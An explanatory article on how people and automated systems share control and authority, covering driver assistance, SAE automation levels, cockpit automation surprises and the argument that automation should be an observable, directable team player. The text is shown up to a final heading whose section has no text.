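# Shared authority between people and automated systems: the team-player argument, driverless cars and air traffic control

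## Control, authority and responsibility when a person and a machine do one task

Shared authority is an arrangement in which a person and an automated system may both act or decide on the same task, at once or by turns. Pilots share authority with autopilots, air traffic controllers with software that helps them keep aircraft apart, and a growing number of drivers with cars that hold their own speed and lane. Researchers study these arrangements in human factors, the field between psychology and engineering that deals with how people work with machines. In each arrangement, someone has to decide who may act, who may overrule whom and who answers for the result. In 2002 Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods argued that such joint systems work well only if the machine behaves as a team player, meaning that people can see what it is doing and redirect it. Other researchers divide authority differently,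 and part of the disagreement depends on the distinctions between control, ability, authority and responsibility, which people blur in everyday speech.

Suppose a driver on a motorway has switched on adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The driver only steers. When a van cuts into the gap, the driver waits for the car to brake. The cruise control detects the van late and brakes hard, and the car behind hits the driver's car. The cruise control was setting the speed then, so in one sense it had control. Yet the driver could have pressed the brake pedal at any time, and the cruise control could not have stopped that. It is even less clear who is to blame. It could be the driver who waited, the driver of the van, the driver behind for following too closely, or the engineers who tuned the sensor.

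### Four terms and a rule

Around 2011, engineers connected with HAVEit, a European research project that built prototypes of highly automated cars and trucks, worked out definitions for cases like this.

Control, in their sense, means influencing a situation so that it develops as the one in control prefers. It normally requires a loop of perceiving, choosing an action, acting and perceiving the result. A driver who holds the wheel but looks down at a phone has broken that loop, because nothing is correcting the steering. Control can also be divided. Before the van appears, the driver controls all of the steering but almost none of the speed.

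Ability is having the skill and means to perceive, decide and act. The means include time, so an excellent driver with only half a second to react has very little ability.

Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do, and the designer usually assigns it beforehand. Control authority is permission to carry out a certain share of the control, and change authority is permission to alter the shares. When an airline co-pilot is flying, for example, the co-pilot has control authority. The captain has change authority even when not touching the controls, and can take over at any time by saying "I take control." With adaptive cruise control, the machine has control authority over speed and the driver has change authority. In the HAVEit prototypes, the automation could propose a new division of control, but only the driver could make the change, except in a few special situations.

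Responsibility is both a duty assigned beforehand to motivate certain actions and an obligation to account afterwards for what happened. Drivers may feel responsible for different things than others will judge them on. Responsibility for the machine's part lies with the people behind it. Commonly, developers are responsible for making the machine work to the state of the art and operators for using it as the manual describes, with exact percentages usually assigned only in lawsuits.

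Ability makes control possible and authority makes it permissible, but neither guarantees that anyone exercises it. A driver who can brake, may brake and ought to brake can still fail to. What the designer can do is keep the terms in proportion, and the HAVEit engineers proposed a consistency rule for this:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be held responsible for more than they had the authority to influence, or be given authority over more than they are able to control. Breaking the first rule is unfair to the person, and breaking the second is unwise whoever gets the blame. These rules set only upper limits, but there is also pressure to increase authority and responsibility. Capable people usually want authority to match their skill, and someone who had both the power and the permission to help in an emergency may have to explain why they did not.

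Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker, who studied how accidents happen and how investigators explain them, described a "double bind" in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think necessary. *Behind Human Error* (1994), by Woods, Cook and two co-authors, describes a case at a nuclear power plant. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures, and this plant's managers required staff to follow them to the letter. The procedures were incomplete, sometimes contradicted one another and could not foresee everything. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a procedure, even a bad one, and also if they followed a bad one and the job failed. Larry Hirschhorn, who studied the plant, wrote that staff felt "accountable for events and actions they can neither influence nor control".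 They coped by covertly working around the rules.

A machine can put people in the same position without any formal order. The book's other case is an expert system, a program that diagnoses faults by asking the operator for data and then issuing advice. The operator is responsible for the diagnosis, but the program controls the problem-solving. The operator is wrong to ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and is also wrong if they rightly distrust the advice but then fail to find the fault unaided. Calling the output "advice" does not change this. Woods and his co-authors describe the research as limited but consistent in finding that operations cope worse with surprises when authority and responsibility are separated. Charles Billings, who wrote on aircraft automation, had already started from the premise that people who remain responsible for safety must keep effective authority.

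Adding ability to the rule matters because a person can have authority and be unable to use it. Suppose the van cuts in 8 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower than the car, and the cruise control does not respond. The car closes the gap in 0.8 seconds. A driver with both feet on the floor needs about a second to notice, decide and reach the pedal, so the driver can do almost nothing to prevent the collision by braking. The driver still has full authority, since the pedal overrides the cruise control, and full responsibility under the usual terms of driver assistance. This breaks the rule because the driver's authority exceeds their ability, yet the driver is still blamed. It is not a double bind in the original sense, because the driver's responsibility does not exceed their authority.

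One solution is to give the machine authority to match its quicker reactions. On a dry road, braking at 9 metres per second squared cancels a speed difference of 10 metres per second within about 5.6 metres, so a system that brakes at once can still avoid the van. Automatic emergency braking works on this principle, and it engages only at the last moment. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, give 0.8 seconds to collision as an example threshold. Another solution is a longer following distance, which gives the driver more time and therefore more ability. A third is to move responsibility for such events to the manufacturer.

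Under the rule, it seems right that the driver can fairly answer for switching on the cruise control and choosing the following distance, because the driver had the authority, the ability and plenty of time to make both choices. A defender of the usual arrangement could cite these choices in reply, but they do not show that the driver can fairly answer for the last 0.8 seconds.

The HAVEit engineers knowingly broke their own rule in one place. Their automation could take over completely in an emergency or if the driver had fallen asleep, but the driver could still override it, even though it had taken over because the driver could no longer cope. The engineers kept the override because the law of the time required it.

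### Sharing control and trading it

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines, distinguishes between sharing and trading control. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, as two people do when they carry a table together. They trade control when they work on the same task at different times, as two people do when they take turns at the wheel on a long drive.

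Trading control requires an extra decision. Inagaki (2003) points out in *Adaptive Automation* that someone or something has to determine when control changes hands and who receives it, and that it matters who makes that decision. The authority to make it is change authority. The driver may trigger the change with a button, or the car may trigger it when time is short, when it reaches a certain place, or when a sensor suggests that the driver is distracted.

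Much of what people call shared control is trading, in which the person and the machine take turns. According to de Winter and colleagues, even specialists use "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human has a vital role. They cite the design researcher Don Norman, who observed that in many of these arrangements the automation carries out the task while the person monitors it. When a car steers itself, for example, the driver watches and waits to take over rather than steering along with it.

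Abbink and his collaborators define shared control more strictly. Person and machine must act together in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A collision warning doesn't qualify, because only the human acts on it. The computer that keeps an unstable fighter aircraft in the air doesn't qualify either, because no pilot could do that part of the job. A steering wheel that pushes gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver steers does qualify, and engineers call this haptic shared control.

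Whether adaptive cruise control counts as sharing or trading control depends on how the task is defined. Inagaki distinguishes three kinds of sharing. In extension, the machine adds to human capability, as power steering does. In relief, it lightens the load, as lane-keeping support does. In partitioning, each side takes a complementary part, as when a driver steers while the computer controls the speed, so cruise control is sharing in his scheme. In the scheme of de Winter and colleagues, the same driver has traded control of speed and steers manually. The driver and the computer share the task if it is defined as driving, but they take turns if it is defined as keeping a distance from the car in front. The narrower definition is more useful for safety because it makes clear who brakes when a van appears.

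### The SAE levels

The usual way to classify automated cars is by the six levels in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | SAE's name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The driver does all the driving |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The car steers or controls speed; the driver does the rest and supervises |
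| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The car steers and controls speed; the driver must supervise |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The car drives within set conditions; the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume driving |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The car needs no driver within set conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The car needs no driver under any conditions a human driver could manage |

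Adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a point-to-point system in some Californian cities in December 2026. That system is much more capable than adaptive cruise control, but it is still driver assistance. Božović (2026) uses Waymo's driverless taxis as the example of Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the line between Levels 3 and 4 has caused enough confusion that clarifying it was a chief aim of the 2021 revision, which also added terms for remote support.

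The levels apply to the feature in use, so one car can move between them during a trip. The scheme excludes emergency braking because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. More important for the consistency rule, the levels describe the role that the design assigns to each party, whatever that party actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control engaged. That person still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it. The scheme therefore defines who has the duty to supervise at Level 2, but whether people are able to do it is an empirical question.

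### Ironies and pitfalls

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave reasons to doubt it long before such cars were on sale. She was a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, and her paper starts from the irony that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make errors that show up later in operation, and they leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. A recent reply, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), rejects the low view of the operator altogether and treats human variability as an asset, without which few of the field's usual remedies would work.

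Automation leaves the operator two tasks, monitoring the process and taking over from the machine. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting in a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may now be inexperienced. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual, and they lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over at once has no time for this.

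Monitoring an automated system may be harder than it looks. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Where the automation decides faster than a person could, and on more information, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". In terms of the consistency rule, the person has responsibility for the monitoring without the ability to do it.

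As remedies, she proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators. She argued that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that nobody should build the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The van at 8 metres is a failure of that sort. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Three decades later, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) similarly warned against automating whenever feasible and against turning active controllers into passive monitors whom society still holds responsible.

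Later researchers sorted these troubles and added to them. The list in de Winter and colleagues has six pitfalls:

- Lost situation and mode awareness: the person no longer knows what is happening around the car, or what the automation is doing.
- Deskilling: manual skill fades for lack of practice.
- Unbalanced workload: long stretches with little to do give way to sudden overload.
- Behavioural adaptation: people use the technology in ways that eat up its safety benefit, for instance by driving faster.
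- Misuse: people rely on the automation more than it deserves.
- Disuse: people leave it off when it would help.

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver with good situation awareness sees the turned front wheel of a parked car, realises that the car may pull out, and gets ready to brake. A mode error is acting as if the automation were in one mode when it is in another. For example, a driver taps the brake, which switches off the adaptive cruise control, forgets about it, and a minute later waits for the car to slow down behind a lorry, so for a moment neither the driver nor the automation controls the speed. Sometimes the driver and the automation both control the car and work against each other, but that mostly annoys the driver, whereas a gap in control can end in a crash. Mode errors are more likely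 when the automation has more modes and when it can change mode without a command.

The evidence behind the six is uneven. Automation does not always reduce situation awareness. In several studies, drivers with a reason to stay attentive noticed more, probably because the car had freed some of their attention. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental proof that automation causes deskilling, since a proper test would have to control how much people use automation over a long period. In the closest classic experiment, from 1958, people practised keeping a model aircraft level and straight, then were tested again after a break. After one or two years they did worse than at the end of practice, but they recovered within about 15 minutes. That recovery time is reassuring for a pilot on a long flight, but it is little help to a driver who has only seconds to respond.

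There is some direct evidence for both behavioural adaptation and misuse. In a simulator study of adaptation, drivers chose higher speeds with adaptive cruise control than without it. In an experiment on misuse, drivers whose automation had always worked braked later in a critical situation than drivers whose automation had worked half the time, presumably because they expected the car to deal with it. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its rare failures more dangerous.

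Designers cannot eliminate both misuse and disuse just by adjusting a system, because reducing one can increase the other. If a warning system reacts to the slightest sign of danger, drivers get false alarms, lose trust and switch it off. If it waits until the danger is certain, the warning may come too late for drivers who rely on it. De Winter and colleagues connect all six pitfalls with traded control, in which the person takes no active part most of the time and has to take over when the automation reaches its limits. Abbink concludes that trading control is itself the problem and that drivers and cars should share control instead. One of his co-authors disagrees and argues that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer.

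## The argument that automated systems must be team players

The team-player argument applies whether drivers and cars steer together or take turns, because either way the driver may need to know what the car is doing and to change it. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) discusses joint systems, in which people and machines do one job together, in complex, changing settings where unplanned events can happen and poor performance can do grave harm. Flying an airliner and driving on a motorway are both examples.

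People have traditionally blamed human error when a joint system of people and machines performs badly. Christoffersen and Woods reply that many of these systems perform adequately only because the people in them are resourceful and adapt to machines that are "uncommunicative and uncooperative". The person and the machine each have abilities and information that the other lacks, so their success with a difficult problem depends on how well they coordinate and use what each has. To be fit for coordination, the machine therefore needs two properties that designers must build in from the beginning, observability and directability. Observability is how well people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability is how easily people can change what the automation does when they see a need to.

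The team-player argument depends heavily on the claim that people keep these systems working. If people were simply the weak part, the obvious remedy would be more automation, or more training and stricter procedures. Breakdowns in human performance contribute to about 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps, which seems to support that remedy. But a count of mishaps leaves out the flights on which a pilot noticed something odd and corrected it, and researchers have to study ordinary work to find those.

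### From space systems to cockpits

Woods had been using the phrase "team player" for at least a decade. He co-wrote *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost et al., 1991), which evaluated NASA's intelligent systems for fault management. These systems help people deal with failures in aerospace equipment while it is running. Fault management depends on combining a program's information with a person's knowledge. For example, a program might read hundreds of sensors, while a flight controller knows that a technician unplugged one of them an hour ago.

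Malin and colleagues recommended a development method in which engineers design the user interaction as part of the intelligent system. This anticipated the later demand to build in the two properties from the beginning. A shorter guide for designers, also called *Making intelligent systems team players*, explained what the phrase meant and made recommendations where common design practice fell short. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) later expanded the requirements to ten in *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in joint human-agent activity*.

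### Automation surprises

The fullest evidence comes from airline cockpits. Woods and Nadine Sarter spent much of the 1990s studying how pilots work with cockpit automation, including the flight management system, which flies a programmed route. They collected pilots' experiences, including some from the Airbus A320, ran an experiment on how well pilots understood the flight management system, and watched crews fly full missions in a simulator. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) combines the results with other researchers' surveys and incident data. Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

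Sarter, Woods and Billings used the term "automation surprises" for these events, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. A surprise can begin when a pilot makes an entry that would be right in another mode, or when the system changes mode by itself because of its internal logic and sensor readings. From then on, the crew are mistaken about what the automation will do, but nothing looks wrong until the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend, or climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

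Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays showing the state of the automation, and by then they might have little time to recover. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works, and feedback about the automation's present and future behaviour is weak.

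The gaps were partly due to limited training time. Some airlines taught only a basic set of modes, so pilots had to learn the rest, including the hardest parts, on their own in service. Training departments also wrote cautionary notes, taught step-by-step recipes and restricted the use of some features. One piece of advice was "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." This is fairly direct support for the claim that people make up for the machine's faults, because the airlines had organised part of their training around doing so.

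Most breakdowns in coordination had no serious consequences. In a few cases, a minor problem grew through a series of misjudgements into a near miss or an accident. Woods and Sarter call this pattern "going sour". In some of these accidents, the automation flew the aircraft into the ground while the crew supervised it. Woods and Sarter paraphrase what pilots told them and give no rates, so their report is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is.

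Manufacturers replied that the aircraft had worked as designed and that accident rates had fallen as automation spread. An Airbus presentation in 1997 attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" partly to clear misuse of the automation. Woods and Sarter thought that blaming designers instead would be no improvement. A mode error, for example, requires both a pilot who loses track of the mode and a system in which the same input has different effects in different modes. The falling accident rate shows that automated aircraft were safe overall, but not how much of that safety came from the automation and how much from crews who had learned to work around it.

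### Too much automation or too little feedback

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that poor feedback causes automation surprises, and that people who respond by automating less have mistaken the cause. The paper, which the Royal Society published in 1990, uses three cases from aviation.

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The loss would have made the aircraft turn to the right, but the autopilot corrected for this until it could correct no further. The crew then had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, and it was severely damaged.

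The second case, which a captain reported to NASA in 1987, ended better. The airliner was losing fuel from one wing at 35,000 feet, and the autopilot was keeping the wings level by turning the control wheel to the right. Nobody noticed the wheel at first. But the second officer, who was feeding all three engines from tank 2, saw that tank 3 was emptying and mentioned it to the captain. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, then noticed the wheel and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft, by then about 2,000 pounds out of balance between the two sides, began to roll.

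Norman asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to the autopilot, and then one who hands it to the first officer. A first officer who had to correct more and more for a failing engine would probably remark on it and wonder aloud what was happening. Norman concludes that the captain loses touch because no such remark is made, whether a person or a machine is flying.

His third case involves no automation. In 1979 the first officer of a commuter aircraft told the captain that their approach was too low. The captain, who was president of the airline and had just hired him, did not answer. He rarely answered such calls, so the first officer did not realise that the captain had become incapacitated, and the aircraft crashed. United Airlines had earlier studied the problem in a simulator by having captains feign a subtle incapacity during the approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit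 the simulated ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise what was wrong and correct it.

The crash supports Norman's point that feedback can fail without any automation. It also weakens his thought experiment by showing that a human colleague does not always provide feedback either. A crew habit of mentioning oddities, even unexplained ones, saved the aircraft with the fuel leak. Norman planned to turn the thought experiment into a real one but had not yet done so. He took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator, in which the second officer missed the turned wheel despite having read the incident report. The replay suggests that the wheel was a poor signal, but it does not test whether a first officer flying by hand would have spoken up.

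### Observability is more than data

The crew with the fuel leak had the relevant data, since the control wheel was in front of them. Woods and Sarter call this data availability, meaning that the data exist somewhere, in some form. Observability depends on how much mental work it takes to interpret the data. Their test for observability is whether the displays help people notice more than they were looking for or expecting.

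A display can pass this test for some things and fail it for others. A fuel gauge shows data about the aircraft. A display of the automation's activity would show that the autopilot is holding the wheel to the right. A display of its next action would show that it will start a descent in two minutes. A display of nearness to a limit would show that the autopilot has used most of its available correction. The crew of the 747 needed this last display most, because it would have let them judge how long they had.

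*Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on teams for the nuclear industry. It found that even in human teams, members tend to assume that if they know what is happening overall, they also know what their colleagues are thinking and doing. Pilots watching height and speed could make the same mistake about an autopilot.

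In the cockpits that Woods and Sarter studied, short mode labels on the primary flight display were the main sign of what the automation was doing. One pilot said that changes could always sneak in "unless you stare at it". Telling pilots to look harder generally did not help. Woods and Sarter wanted displays that draw attention to changes, show what should happen next and when, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. The moving map already did this for the horizontal route, because it showed both where the aircraft was and where it was going. Climbs and descents are harder to show, because the display has to combine the route with height and time.

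Showing that a limit is near is also difficult because a simple alarm goes off when a value crosses a threshold, and designers often set the threshold so that the alarm sounds too early or too late. A sound that plays whenever the automation makes any correction soon becomes a nuisance. A good human partner comments when the work becomes unusually hard, and does so more urgently as the trouble grows. Woods and Sarter therefore proposed feedback that escalates in stages, with prototypes tested on crews to find how strong each stage should be and when it should come.

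This is also why they thought designers could not leave observability until the end. If engineers add a new alarm for each problem as it turns up, crews get more data and find it harder to pick out what matters. But designers have little reason to start earlier. As Norman points out, the automation works without giving the crew feedback, so an engineer asked to make a device hold the wings level has finished when the wings stay level.

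### Directability is more than an off switch

Seeing that a machine is doing the wrong thing is of limited use to someone who cannot change what it does. Most automation has an off switch, and designers often offer it as the remedy, since a person who dislikes what the machine is doing can take over. Woods and Sarter compare this to a colleague who says "either you do it or I'll do it". The system is then either fully automatic or fully manual, and the person and the machine never work on the problem together.

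Suppose a program plans a diversion around a storm, but the pilot has just heard by radio that the program's chosen airport is about to close. If the pilot's only control is an off switch, the pilot must either follow a plan that will not work or calculate the route and fuel by hand in bad weather. If the pilot can instead rule out that airport and have the program plan again, the new plan uses both the pilot's information and the program's calculating power. Woods and Sarter report that earlier work on space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation had found all-or-nothing control to be a poor arrangement.

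An off switch gives a person change authority, but directability also lets them influence how the machine uses its share of control. Sometimes a person will want to specify each decision and its order, and sometimes they will only want to make a broad correction. Woods and Sarter admit that designing for this whole range is difficult.

The person must also be able to redirect the machine quickly. When trouble grows or the pace increases, people have more to monitor, work out and communicate, and any extra work the interface requires comes at the same time. A route change that takes a dozen keystrokes is a small nuisance in cruise but may be impossible during a busy approach, so the pilot may be unable to redirect the aircraft despite having the authority to do so.

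Being able to redirect a machine also carries a risk, because a person may be tempted to keep trying for too long. Woods and Sarter heard of incidents in which pilots kept trying to get a mode to do what they had programmed, when they should have switched to a more direct way of flying. A directable machine therefore still needs an off switch, and people still have to learn when to use it.

### Would better automation remove the need?

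An engineer might object that all of this is a stopgap. If the 747's autopilot could have diagnosed the failing engine and dealt with it, the crew would not have needed to see its corrections. On this view, money spent on displays would be better spent on making the automation more capable.

Norman writes that if equipment never failed and could handle every situation, there would be no need for an operator or for feedback. He thought the automation of his day was too weak rather than too powerful. It could take over people's work, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would. He wanted designers to make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. *The Human Side of Automation* similarly argues that full automation of cars is good, but that the path to it leads through dangerous stages of partial automation. Norman has argued that the danger is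 greatest when automation is "mostly there" and the people supervising it become complacent.

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, go further and argue that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs collaborative skills. Woods and Sarter's findings suggest one reason. A more capable machine does more without a command, which is one of the conditions for automation surprises. Unless observability improves at the same rate, people have more to misunderstand.

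But a greater need for coordination does not have to mean greater danger. Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle once in 100 hours, and its driver copes with nine out of ten of these. That leaves one failure in 1,000 hours. Now suppose engineers reduce these situations to one in 10,000 hours, but the driver is by then so out of practice that they never cope. That leaves one failure in 10,000 hours, so the car is ten times safer. The objection is therefore stronger than it may first appear, since a large enough gain in capability can outweigh a complete loss of coordination. But if the improved car helped its driver to cope half the time, it would halve the remaining failures. Better automation is a reason to give up on coordination only if nobody has to step in any more, or if stepping in could not help.

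### Cruise control as a team player

Researchers have long tried to apply lessons from aviation to cars, as Young, Stanton and Harris did in *Driving automation*, though the lessons do not necessarily transfer. Adaptive cruise control is a good test of whether they do, because drivers can have the same trouble with it as pilots have with autopilots. Larsson (2013), in *Automation and the nature of driving*, notes earlier findings that drivers may respond more slowly to a hazard if the cruise control suddenly fails.

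Suppose the cruise control can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, a third of what the brakes can do on a dry road. A dashboard that shows only the set speed and the chosen gap provides data. To make the system's activity and intentions observable, it would also have to show how hard the car is braking, which vehicle it is following, and that it will speed up as soon as the lorry ahead leaves the lane. A bar could fill as the braking approaches the cruise control's limit.

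The bar could help a driver brake sooner. If the lorry brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the cruise control can match it using two thirds of its braking capacity. If the lorry then brakes at 7, the cruise control can manage only 3, so the car closes on the lorry faster by 4 metres per second every second. A driver who has seen the bar filling and has a foot over the pedal might brake within a second, by which time the gap has shrunk by 2 metres. A driver who first has to notice the shrinking gap might take 2.5 seconds, by which time it has shrunk by 12.5 metres.

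Observability is most useful when trouble builds up gradually, as it did with the failing engine and the leaking tank, but no display would help with the van that cuts in 8 metres ahead.

As for directability, suppose a driver using cruise control on a motorway needs to make space for a car joining from a slip road. Braking switches the cruise control off, and the driver may later forget that it is off. If the driver can instead widen the gap with one press of a button, the cruise control makes the space and stays on. Cruise control with an adjustable following distance therefore passes part of the test, provided that the driver can find the button without looking.

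The main difficulty in cars is that a display showing what the automation is doing can draw the driver's eyes away from the traffic. Davidsson and Alm (2009) brought the team-player approach from aviation and industry to cars in *Applying the "Team Player" Approach on Car Design*. Davidsson's thesis of the same year, *Adaptive driver information*, reports that the approach showed potential but that designers would have to solve its visual impact on driving. A pilot in cruise can usually study a display for several seconds, but a driver travelling at 30 metres per second who looks down for 2 seconds covers 60 metres without watching the road.

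The thesis considers reducing the load by having the car adapt what it displays to the situation and the driver's state. But this is automation too, and it can cause mode errors and misplaced trust. Jörgner and Davidsson (2013), in *Flexible and Adaptive Driver Information*, came to the same conclusion at the end of a project at Volvo. They advised designers to use the team-player approach and have driver and car work together instead of dividing the work between them. However, the prototypes they tested were meant to help drivers cope with monotonous roads, so the tests do not show whether cars designed as team players are safer.

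Such a comparison would need a way to measure how well a driver and a car cooperate. Petermeijer, Tinga and colleagues write in *What makes a good team?* that researchers and designers widely view the driver and the automation as partners, but still lack a structured way to assess the quality of the interaction.

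## Whether a machine can be a teammate

Calling a driver and a car partners assumes that a machine can be a partner. The two properties that Christoffersen and Woods asked for, observability and directability, don't settle whether it can, since a well-made lathe could have both. In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich started from what people need from one another when they work together. They turned those needs into ten challenges for designers, and conceded that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully meet the first.

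### What people need from each other

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues took much of their account from Herbert Clark's study of conversation, in which each speaker has to keep track of what the other has understood. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004) extended Clark's ideas to relay races, football coaching and road traffic.

One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home. If she has agreed to lead, she drives more slowly than she would alone and avoids a short cut that would be hard to follow. But suppose a friend arranged the convoy, and neither driver is sure what the other agreed to. Bob might see Alice turn down several side streets, decide she is lost and leave, and Alice would circle back to look for him. Or Bob might make one wrong turn, and Alice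 would conclude he knows the way and drive off.

The convoy lacks a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together. Under it, people put aside some of their short-term aims, repair misunderstandings, and tell the others before they drop out. They also have to be mutually predictable, so that Bob can tell when Alice is about to turn, and mutually directable, so that Alice slows down if he flashes his headlights. They need common ground as well, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and can count on each other to share. Common ground lets a relay runner shout a single word and have the next runner reach back for the baton.

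Common ground takes continual work. At an Army exercise that Klein and his co-authors observed, a critical event appeared on the staff's large shared display. The brigade commander still called one of his staff about it, because the display could not show him whether that person had noticed.

Some of the ten challenges concern commitment. The machine has to enter into the compact, negotiate goals when the situation changes, and treat plans as open to revision. Others concern mutual understanding. The machine has to have an adequate model of what its partners are trying to do, interpret their signals, behave predictably, and make its own status and intentions obvious. The rest concern influence and the effort coordination takes. People must be able to direct the machine, and it must draw their attention to what matters without flooding them with messages or making coordination more work than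 it is worth.

### Warning of trouble before it becomes failure

Two of these demands are especially hard for machines to meet. One is to signal trouble while there is still time to act. Ice can leave one wing of an aircraft with less lift than the other. The autopilot's corrections hide the imbalance, as they hid the 747's failing engine, and the aircraft may lurch when the crew take over late.

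An alarm with a fixed threshold sounds too early or too late because trouble grows at different speeds. Suppose an alarm sounds when the autopilot has used 80 per cent of its available correction. If ice uses up one percentage point a minute, the crew have 20 minutes left, but if it uses up one point a second, they have 20 seconds. Lowering the threshold to 30 per cent would give them 70 seconds in the fast case, but gusts might then set off the alarm many times in an ordinary flight.

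A first officer flying by hand would consider how fast the trouble was growing, whether the captain already knew about the ice, and whether the captain was busy with something more urgent. The staged feedback that Woods and Sarter proposed would show that the trouble was growing, but the autopilot still could not detect what the captain had noticed. Klein and his co-authors regarded this as a judgement about a relationship between partners, so they expected it to push the limits of technology. They also asked how a machine could notice, as a good colleague does, that someone is struggling but has not yet failed.

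### Staying predictable while adapting

The other hard demand is to adapt without becoming unpredictable. Suppose a car learns that its driver prefers to brake late and starts braking later itself. The driver used to know when the car would slow down, and could suspect a failure if it didn't. Now, if the car doesn't slow down at the usual point, it might have failed or it might have adapted. Klein and colleagues add that operators may become reluctant to adjust their own behaviour to a system that keeps adjusting to theirs.

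Even a fixed program can be unpredictable to the people who use it. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, which Klein and colleagues describe, pilots programmed an approach with altitude limits at several points along the route. Air traffic control then moved them to another runway. When a pilot entered the new runway, the software deleted the altitude limits, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened. Another 12 noticed too late to keep the aircraft within the limits, so only 2 recovered in time. A human colleague would have kept the limits, knowing that the change of runway did not affect them. The software worked as its designers had specified, so anyone who knew the specification could have predicted the deletion, but few pilots could have used that knowledge in time.

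Klein and colleagues recommend policies, which are rules that people can change while the system is running and that a separate mechanism enforces. For example, a rule that the car must stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the one in front would let it adapt to the driver within a known limit. People could then predict the behaviour they care about most, while the rest stayed flexible. If software also adjusts the limits, the difficulty of prediction returns, because people have to predict the adjustments.

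### The asymmetry between people and machines

Klein and colleagues made a broad concession about the Basic Compact. They imagined that machines might one day join a team as a young child can, taking language literally, anticipating poorly and grasping little nuance. Charles Billings and Woods argued that people and machines differ so much in their ability to coordinate that human-machine teams will always be difficult to design.

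In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) traced the difference to what he called Norbert's Contrast, after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Artificial agents take things literally and are disconnected from the world, while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in what happens. In his view, both tend to fall back to these starting points without continued effort.

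In 2004, for example, route planners could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which streets and landmarks the traveller already knows. The traveller had to make up for what the software lacked.

Norbert's Contrast combines two claims about machines, that they are literal-minded and that they have no stake in the outcome. Better technology could make them less literal-minded, but it would not by itself give them a stake. A machine without a stake may still coordinate well, so the second claim bears more on whether a machine can make a commitment than on whether it can be useful.

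William Clancey, whom Klein and colleagues discuss, thought machines were too different from people for the words "teamwork" and "collaboration" to apply. In his view, a true collaborator has a personal project as well as an assigned task, and machines should be called assistants. Klein and colleagues had some sympathy with this view but kept the words because they thought comparing machines with human teammates would help designers avoid surprises.

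### The case for tools

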